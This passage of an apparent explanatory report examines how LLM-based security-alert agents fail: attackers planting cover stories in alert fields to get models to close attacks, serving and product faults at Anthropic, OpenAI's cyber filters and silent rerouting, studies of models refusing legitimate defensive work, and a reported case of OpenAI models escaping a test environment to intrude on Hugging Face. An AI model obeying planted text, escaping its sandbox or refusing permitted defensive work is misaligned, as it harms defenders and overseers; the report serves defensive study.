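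*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes the closest experiment on security alerts. In a simulated company network, an attacker wrote text into fields that a real attacker could control, such as a program's command line, and could try again after seeing the model's verdict. Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases before the attacker added any text. Of the remaining 27, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. The larger Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without any added text and 17% of the others after one attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share. The attempts that succeeded mostly used plausible cover stories, while direct orders to mark the alert as harmless rarely worked.

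Canale's results show that innocent explanations can hide attacks from a model, but not that agreeableness is the reason. A model that is not agreeable could also be misled by a good cover story. Testing whether agreeableness is the cause would require giving the same alerts to a more and a less agreeable version of one model, and no such experiment appears to have been published.

Agreeableness could also push verdicts the other way. A security agent often works without a user in conversation, and the request it receives may already call the activity suspicious. An agreeable model would accept that description and isolate more healthy machines. In Tsegai and colleagues' agent, the deciding model might side with the challenger, whichever verdict the challenger prefers.

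There is better evidence that reward signals can change how readily a model closes alerts. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending a false alarm to a person earned 0, and sending an attack earned 0.5. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are:

Close: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Send to a person: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

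Closing earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4, so the reward favours closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had never seen; afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% across six training runs. Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive but could not confirm it. However, in one run with a model that had seen every attack type, the same method reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%. As with GPT-4o, each reward looked reasonable by itself, and the failures appeared on cases that the training had not covered.

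## Two Anthropic post-mortems: serving faults in 2025 and product changes in 2026

A model can also give worse answers when its weights haven't changed. This happened twice with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In August and September 2025, faults in the software that runs the models degraded some answers over about six weeks. In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed the program around the models in Claude Code, its coding tool, and users again got worse results.

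Anthropic published a post-mortem, an engineering account of a failure and its causes, after each episode. Neither post-mortem mentions security agents, but the two episodes affected two common ways to build one on Claude. A security vendor can call a model directly through the API, which the 2025 faults affected, or build on Anthropic's agent toolkit, which the 2026 changes affected.

### Three serving faults behind unchanged model names

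Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in these systems.

The misrouting fault began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its machines raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers or how much worse the answers were.

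About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many because the routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Suppose a security agent makes ten calls per alert. If each call had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, about 83% of investigations (1 − 0.84¹⁰) would contain at least one degraded answer. With perfectly sticky routing, only 16% would, but every answer in them would be degraded, so the agent could not correct a bad step with a later good one.

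The output-corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured the API servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

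A person would notice a Thai greeting in an English answer at once, but there may be no one reading a security agent's intermediate text. A stray character in the agent's verdict could stop the vendor's code from parsing it. A stray character in a log search could make the search return nothing, and the agent might conclude that nothing had happened.

The token-selection fault was harder to find. For each token a model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving software picks one at random from the likeliest, in proportion to their probabilities. To find the likeliest tokens quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among improbable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token.

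Suppose the model has recognised an attack and is about to write its verdict, with these invented probabilities:

malicious 0.90, benign 0.08, unclear 0.02

If the software drops "malicious", it picks "benign" from the other two with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 80%. The agent then closes the alert even though the model had assessed it correctly.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, rewrote the code and removed the workaround. This exposed the compiler bug, which the workaround had been hiding. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. It could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on, so the same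 prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed the token-selection fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug, and then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens. This fix could itself change answers slightly, and Anthropic told customers that in rare cases they might want to readjust their sampling settings.

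Pinning would not have protected against any of these faults, because the model's weights were correct throughout. The faults were in how Anthropic routed requests and how its software turned the model's probabilities into text. A vendor that had pinned Sonnet 4 would have received the same degraded answers as everyone else.

The choice of cloud host made a bigger difference. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither host. A second agent calling the same model through a different host could therefore have caught some of these errors.

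### Why Anthropic's tests missed the serving faults

Before releasing a change to its servers, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried the change on a small "canary" group. These tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that grades the final answer.

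An average score can also hide a small share of misrouted requests. Suppose the right server answers 95% of test questions correctly and the wrong one 80%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.008 × 15 = 0.12 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 points, so the test could not reliably detect the drop. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 2.4 points, which the test would probably detect, but only if it went through the public servers during the hours when the share was that high. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

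User reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may look at conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which made the bad answers harder to find. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change in traffic.

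Anthropic first gave the dates of the misrouting fault in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the fault began. The company said there that it had rolled out a fix. According to the post-mortem, the rollout was complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI only by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. A security vendor that had switched off automatic isolation and turned it back on after the notice could have done so a week early.

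### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands, calling a Claude model at each step. Anthropic also sells the same machinery as the Agent SDK, a toolkit with which other companies build agents of their own. Cowork, another Anthropic product, runs on the SDK, according to a company statement quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*

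Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes. The changes affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Cowork, but not the API.

| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April, longer for some subscribers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
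| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could raise the setting, but most left it at medium. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

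Effort affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). A security agent at lower effort would therefore probably gather less evidence. In the two o'clock example, it might look up the transfer's destination but not check the previous month's transfers, which would help it tell a backup from a theft. A small average loss of capability could hide a larger loss on cases like this, where the answer depends on one more search.

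Anthropic did announce the effort change. The release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, list it for Max and Team subscribers. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that a dialog had also told users about the change and let them opt out. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to read such a dialog. One person replied to Cherny that he had not known of the change until output quality "nosedived", and that repairing the damage took him about a day.

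The effort change also ended on different dates for different customers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 7 April high effort became the default again for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who used an API key or a cloud host. Most security vendors would fall into this last group, which the March notes had not named. Pro and Max subscribers stayed on medium effort until a release after 20 April, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*.

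### How the deletion fault worked

During a long task, Claude Code normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back to it with each request, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. This makes the requests long, so Anthropic's servers save time and money by keeping a processed copy of recent text, called a cache, which they discard after a period without activity. If a user returned after more than an hour, the first request was therefore slow and expensive. Anthropic meant to shorten that one request by removing the older reasoning.

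In an invented example of this sequence, a security agent is investigating the two o'clock transfer and has written four blocks of reasoning between its searches.

1. The agent asks an analyst whether the backup schedule has changed, and the analyst takes 70 minutes to reply.
2. Because the pause exceeded an hour, the toolkit tells the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The model still sees its earlier searches and their results, but it no longer sees why it ran the first ones or what it concluded from them. Anthropic intended this much.
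3. The toolkit should now drop the instruction. Because of the fault, it repeats the instruction with every later request.
4. The model writes a fifth block, and the next request keeps the fifth and discards the fourth. From here on the model never has more than one block of its earlier reasoning.
5. If the analyst sends another message while a search is running, a new turn begins, and the model also loses the reasoning behind that search.

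Users of Claude Code saw this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Their usage allowances probably also ran out faster, because each shortened request no longer matched the cached copy. A security agent might have noted in its second block that the program called "nightly-backup" had no valid signature and needed checking. After the pause, it would still see the program's harmless-sounding name but would no longer have that note.

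The fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only after a long pause, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One was internal and concerned message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its code-review tool later found the fault when running on Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but missed it on Opus 4.6.

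Anthropic described long pauses as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, disagreed. He had eleven sessions with such pauses open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. Security agents could also pause this long often, because many organisations want a person to approve an action, and that person may be asleep or busy. A vendor that tested its agent by running a reference alert set from start to finish would not trigger the fault, because the run would never pause for an hour.

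### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which makes it better at hard problems but slower and more expensive. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the earlier complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

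Anthropic did not publish the number of test problems, so it is unclear whether the earlier tests covered the wrong tasks or were too small. Small size alone could explain why they missed the drop. If a model solves 80% of the problems, a comparison of two versions on separate sets of 300 has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance often produces a 3-point difference. Detecting a real 3-point drop four times out of five takes about 2,800 problems per version at the usual 5% threshold, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same problems. Chance could also have contributed to the 3% figure, since only one of the broader evaluations showed it, but Anthropic found the same drop in two models, which makes a real effect more likely.

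A security vendor has good reasons to add a similar line, since analysts like short case notes and shorter answers cost less. Twenty-five words are enough to name the next search, but may be too few to compare a backup with a theft and say which evidence would decide between them. It is unknown whether a 3% loss in coding performance would carry over to alert sorting. If it meant 3 more wrong verdicts in every 100, the hypothetical vendor with 200,000 alerts a day would make 6,000 more mistakes daily.

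Anthropic did not tell customers about the limit when it was introduced. The release notes for 16 April list dozens of changes, including some as small as how single keys behave, but do not mention the limit. The notes for 10 April, the day Anthropic fixed the deletion fault, do not clearly describe that fault either.

Some users suspect that the length limit stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats one Reddit user's report as independent confirmation that instructions to be brief remained. But the wording that the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differs from the length limit, so Anthropic may have removed the limit and left other requests for brevity in place.

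### How the schedules hid the pattern

The three changes affected different users at different times, so they did not appear as one decline. A Pro subscriber using Opus 4.6 had medium effort from March until after 20 April, and the other two changes began and ended during that period. A company using an API key returned to high effort on 7 April and stopped experiencing the deletion fault on 10 April. None of the changes then affected it for six days, until the length limit began. On 14 April, the company would have seen nothing wrong, while the Pro subscriber would still have had a problem. Someone who started with Opus 4.7 experienced only the length limit.

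Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on 16 April that the company acknowledged adjusting the default effort but denied doing so because of a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had fixed the deletion fault six days earlier, and it introduced the length limit on the day of the report.

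Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, had analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions with nearly 235,000 tool calls. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, she found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. Cases in which it gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

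She detected a real decline but probably misidentified its cause. She linked it to a setting that hides the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that the setting affects only the display, and that it may have distorted her analysis because it also keeps reasoning out of the stored transcripts. Her data also suggested that reasoning had become about two-thirds shorter by late February, before any of the three changes in the post-mortem. Cherny pointed to another change that month, a mode in which Opus 4.6 determines how long to think. Customers can use session records to detect that an agent behaves differently, but here, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy and Grok's July posts, the company's own engineers had to establish the cause.

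Anthropic's explanation did not satisfy everyone. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, complaints of "gaslighting" and warnings from cybersecurity professionals about degraded code. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need to be alerted during an incident rather than given a detailed account weeks later. Its claim that Anthropic "silently" degraded the tool for seven weeks is overstated for the effort change, which the company had announced, but more accurate for the other two changes.

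Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This fits its account only if "models" excludes product settings, because the company knew from its tests that medium effort was slightly less capable. The distinction makes no practical difference to a customer whose agent runs fewer searches.

### Building on the toolkit or calling the API

A security vendor that calls the API directly writes its own system prompt, chooses the effort level and decides how much earlier reasoning to send. In Claude Code, Anthropic's software handles these tasks, and all three of the 2026 changes affected how it does so. A direct caller can still make the same mistakes in its own code, but it chooses when to release changes to that code.

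A vendor that builds on the Agent SDK saves months of engineering but becomes subject to Anthropic's product decisions. It also remains exposed to faults in the API, which the SDK calls. The 2025 misrouting affected Claude Code users because Claude Code calls the same API.

Anthropic delivered its repairs in numbered versions of Claude Code, which suggests that a toolkit vendor could have avoided at least some of the changes by staying on a version from before 4 March. But that vendor would also have missed the versions of 9 and 10 April, which closed security holes, including one that let a disguised command run without permission. A security agent handles text that attackers write, so its vendor can hardly go without such fixes for long. Updating can also override a user's choice of model. The release of 4 March removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude Code on Anthropic's own API and moved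 users who had pinned them to Opus 4.6.

The toolkit sends the effort level, system prompt and earlier reasoning to the API, so a vendor that records complete requests can look for the 2026 product changes by comparing requests from before and after an update. On 16 April, in the release that went out with the length limit, Anthropic added an option to log full requests and responses. The serving faults of 2025 changed the answers but not the requests, so a vendor would have had to test the answers to detect them.

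A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that interactive users notice a drop in quality and adjust, while in an automated pipeline the error surfaces several tasks later.

### Anthropic's remedies and the later evidence

After the 2026 failures, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also promised to send instructions meant for one model only to that model. The length limit had been written with Opus 4.7 in mind but also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company will add gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before its wider release, for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. More employees will use the exact public version, and the company will explain product decisions on a new X account.

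These steps address the causes that Anthropic found. Per-model tests would probably have caught the length limit if they had included the evaluation that later showed the drop. The deletion fault is harder to catch, because a soak period reveals it only if people in the first group leave sessions idle for an hour and someone connects their complaints with the change.

The tests Anthropic added after the 2025 faults may have helped it confirm immediately in 2026 that its API and serving systems were unaffected. But those tests covered the servers, and the 2026 failures came from the product built on top of them.

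No published measurement appears to show whether the 2026 remedies have worked, and the changes have continued. In late May, Opus 4.8 became Claude Code's default for several types of account, including users of the Anthropic API (Anthropic, 2026). In July, Willison noted that the system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse. The cut may have come from the line-by-line testing that Anthropic had promised, but it was far larger than the edit that caused trouble in April.

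Frequent updates leave customers little time to run their own tests. Claude Code was at version 2.1.114 on 18 April and had reached 2.1.277 by 18 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*. That is slightly more than one version number a day, although Anthropic left out some numbers. A security vendor that spent a week testing each update would have to skip most of them.

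## OpenAI's cybersecurity filters since February 2026: requests diverted or refused

Anthropic's faults degraded answers that customers still received, but a model developer can also refuse a request or pass it to a weaker model. OpenAI introduced safeguards that could do either when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. It announced the safeguards the same day, but at first most users got no notice when a filter caught one of their requests. The filters screen for the kind of text that security agents routinely handle.

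### Why OpenAI added the filters

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks (Fortune, 2026). But the model had reached every warning threshold in OpenAI's tests, so the company could not rule this out and chose to be cautious, according to Zvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

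Attackers and defenders often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing software or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI acknowledged that while it adjusted its safeguards, they might affect security professionals.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials. For less obvious cases, it used two levels of safety classifiers. One detected questions about cybersecurity, and the other assessed whether they were safe to answer. When the classifiers found a high risk, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable of hacking. It also tracked the risk of each account and could cut an account off from GPT-5.3-Codex until the user verified their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber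 Safety* says the company planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

According to the same page, the safeguards will affect "a very small portion of traffic". Even if that is true, a security vendor could lose much of its service. If security agents sent one in every 1,000 requests that OpenAI receives and the classifiers flagged half of them, only 0.05% of all traffic would be flagged, but the agents would lose half their answers.

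### Diverted requests and wrong flags

A diversion is harder for software to detect than a refusal because an agent that requests a verdict from GPT-5.3-Codex still receives one in the right format, but from GPT-5.2. OpenAI's logs of API requests recorded which model had answered. At first, Codex showed a notice only in a test version of its command-line program, and OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other Codex products within days.

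In the meantime, one paying user discovered the diversion and described it in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. According to the post, Codex worked normally until the afternoon of 12 February, when it became slower and its answers felt different. The detailed log showed that a December 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.2 was answering the requests. The user later reported that the diversion had returned even after identity verification.

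A fault in OpenAI's systems reportedly caused some of the wrong flags that month by marking ordinary users as possible hackers. OpenAI appears to have fixed it, but users' reports do not show how many accounts it affected or for how long. One participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that false cybersecurity alarms were locking people out of a model they had already been using.

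False flags continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a user whom the classifier flagged in April during routine work on a program's interface that was unrelated to security. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. Such tuning can change which requests get through, even for a vendor that has pinned the model.

This diversion no longer applies to many users. By early June, OpenAI had removed both models from Codex for people with ChatGPT subscriptions, according to a developer forum thread in which a user asked for GPT-5.3-Codex back (KenkoGeek, 2026). OpenAI kept the filters but changed their rules.

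### The API rules in November 2026

Security vendors are more likely to use the API than Codex, and OpenAI applies different safeguards to the API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers API models that the company grades High or Critical in cybersecurity. If a customer's suspicious traffic passes unpublished thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to the model, and requests then return a `cyber_policy` error. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period in its appeal instructions, which suggests that a restriction normally lasts a week.

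If a vendor attaches a `safety_identifier` to each request, which identifies the end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the vendor's whole organisation.

For a security vendor with 1,000 customers, this matters a great deal. Suppose each customer's traffic has a 0.1% chance per week of passing the threshold, perhaps because a real intrusion has filled its alerts with attack commands. If the vendor labels its requests by customer, any given customer loses its agent about once in 1,000 weeks. If the vendor sends everything under one unlabelled account, the chance that at least one customer triggers a suspension for all of them in a given week is

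1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The calculation assumes that customers are independent and that the thresholds apply to each one separately. If OpenAI instead counts traffic across the vendor's whole account, the vendor could pass the threshold even sooner, and all 1,000 agents could fail together even though nobody had changed the model, the prompt or the filter.

OpenAI runs an additional check on each request from companies that have arranged for it not to store their data, and it can block individual requests. A security vendor might well want such an arrangement, since its requests contain customers' logs. When an answer is streamed, the error from a blocked request can arrive partway through, so an agent that acts on the first part might start isolating a machine before it has the rest of the reasoning.

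### Verified access and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI now runs its verified access for defenders under the name Daybreak. The Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. The Red tier adds authorised attack testing and requires stricter vetting. Approval reduces refusals only on certain models:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
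| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

If a company with Blue access upgrades its agent from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent goes back to standard safeguards, even though the company's approval hasn't changed. The upgraded agent could be better at judging alerts but more likely to refuse to analyze them.

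Even after approval, an administrator has to enable the reduction for a project, and the software can then choose a tier in each request. On earlier models, a request that did not specify a tier received the highest one available to the project. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it receives standard safeguards, so a programmer who changed only the model name could lose the reduction. OpenAI documents this change, so it is not a silent update, but it would be easy to miss in an upgrade.

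The more important restriction for commercial agents is that OpenAI bars customers from enabling Daybreak in products that serve outside users. A bank that builds its own security agent can apply for Blue access, but a vendor cannot use Blue access to run an agent it sells to the bank. OpenAI refers such vendors to a separate partner programme, and agents sold outside that programme run under the standard safeguards.

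### How often models refuse defenders

Few studies have measured how often language models refuse legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, does so most directly. It examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate in that setting. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's openly published Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

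The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing an offensive term such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Refusal rates by task were highest for system hardening, which means securing a computer's settings, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

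The models seem to have reacted more to how closely a request resembled harmful ones in general than to particular forbidden words. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from the overall meaning of each request and another to predict them from offensive terms and claims of authorisation. Given one refused and one answered request, the first program would pick out the refused one 83% of the time and the second 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

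Students who said they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition, were refused more often than the rest (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. This could affect security agents, whose system prompts often state that they do authorised defensive work. But the students who mentioned permission may also have been making riskier requests. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by rewriting requests to remove the claims, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They describe rewriting the refused requests, and if they reran only those, some of the fall could be chance, since a model that refuses once may answer on a second try.

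The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined an offensive term with a claim of authorisation, is also its weakest. The reported percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained an offensive term and that about 10 of these also claimed authorisation, so the 50% represents about five refusals.

The researchers' method of counting refusals probably also inflated the rates. Their program searched the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%, so they describe their rates as upper bounds. The 2.72 figure is also limited because it compares all requests that contain offensive terms with all those that don't, and the two groups probably asked for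 different kinds of help.

The competition is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent is refused today. The students typed single questions into a chat, whereas an agent sends a long text containing a vendor's instructions, an alert record and search results. The study also covered older models, without the separate classifiers that OpenAI added in 2026. Sorting alerts is probably more like log analysis, which had no refusals, than like system hardening. Refusals become more likely when the agent then examines the malicious file or command behind an alert.

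### A blocked investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hosted models blocked a real investigation at that later stage. Hugging Face, which hosts openly published AI models, had detected an intrusion that turned out to be the work of OpenAI models, which had escaped from a test environment. *The safety penalty*, published in August by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, uses the case to warn security teams about depending on hosted models. The first-hand account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

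A language model that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts had helped to detect the intrusion, which was exposed by links between several alerts. The security team then wanted to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its requests contained real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the attacker's control servers. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

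The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Cisco Talos writes that the switch delayed the response, but neither account gives the length of the delay.

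Hugging Face did not name the models that blocked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic, which put a new filter on Claude Fable 5 that summer. If that identification is correct, the case is evidence about hosted models in general but not about OpenAI's filters. The case also does not show that a change caused the refusal, because Hugging Face does not report that the same requests had worked before.

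Few companies could have recovered as easily as Hugging Face, which already had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself. It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Another response is to avoid upgrading. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Pinning an older model this way works at most until the developer retires it.

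### What an agent does after a refusal

When a request fails, a person can ask a colleague or do the work by hand, but an agent does whatever its programmers decided in advance. They may have set it to close the alert, escalate it to a person, retry the same request or send the request to a fallback model.

This choice matters more with a stricter filter, which will probably block a larger share of real attacks than of false alarms because records of real attacks contain more attack commands. Suppose the invented vendor's 1,000 customers again produce 200,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real attacks, and the agents normally close 5 of those by mistake. The model developer then tightens its filter, which now blocks 5% of false alarms and 40% of real attacks. The filter blocks about 10,000 alerts a day, including 40 real attacks. The agents still judge the other 60 attacks and wrongly close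 3 of them.

| What the agents do with blocked alerts | Attacks missed per day | Extra reviews per customer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Close them | 43 | 0 |
| Escalate them | 3, plus any that reviewers miss | about 10 |
| Send them to a fallback model that wrongly closes 15% of attacks | 9 | 0 |

Closing blocked alerts is the worst choice in this example and the hardest to notice, because missed attacks rise more than eightfold while the customers' workload stays the same or falls. A programmer can cause this by accident by writing code that treats every answer other than "malicious" as harmless. Campbell and colleagues warn of a similar outcome, in which an agent fails silently and reports the task as complete.

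Escalation is safer. Ten extra reviews at ten minutes each add about an hour and forty minutes of work per customer, which most teams could manage for a while. If the developer instead suspends the vendor's whole account, every customer has to review all 200 alerts, which takes more than 33 hours of work a day. The team would have to leave most alerts unread, so escalating them all would also lead to missed attacks. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that even an ordinary escalation takes time that an attacker can use.

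Escalations can also surge without any change to the filter. When criminals send the same malicious file to thousands of companies in one morning, the resulting alerts all contain similar text, and the filter may block them at every company. Analysts then have to handle the extra escalations on the day they are busiest.

Retrying helps when a server is overloaded, but sending the same text through a filter again will probably produce the same result. Each retry may also count as another suspicious request. If the agents retry each of the 10,000 blocked alerts three times, the developer sees 40,000 suspicious requests a day from one account instead of 10,000. Automatic retries could therefore turn a partial failure into a suspension of the whole account.

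A fallback model keeps verdicts automatic, but it may behave differently from the main model, so the vendor has to test both. Cisco Talos names consistency between the two as the main difficulty of this design. A fallback from the same developer may also be subject to the same filter. One from another developer needs enough capacity for when all customers need it at once.

OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each action before it runs and to "fail closed when review is unavailable", meaning the action does not run. This prevents false isolations, but it also leaves an intruder connected when the action would have cut them off from the network.

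As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, a small risk per request adds up over a long investigation. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being refused, 9.6% of ten-request investigations would have at least one refusal. The requests are not independent, however, because the agent resends the earlier evidence each time. Once a search has returned an attacker's command, every later request includes it, and the filter may block the rest of the investigation.

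Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. A vendor can do this much better than any one customer. If blocked alerts rise from 1% to 5%, the hypothetical vendor sees them go from about 80 an hour to more than 400, far beyond ordinary variation, while a single customer sees them go from two a day to ten. The vendor will count refusals correctly only if its code records them as refusals, rather than as unreadable answers or closed alerts. The code must also compare the model named in each response with the one it requested to detect diversions.

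## Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026: withdrawn within hours, returned with a new filter

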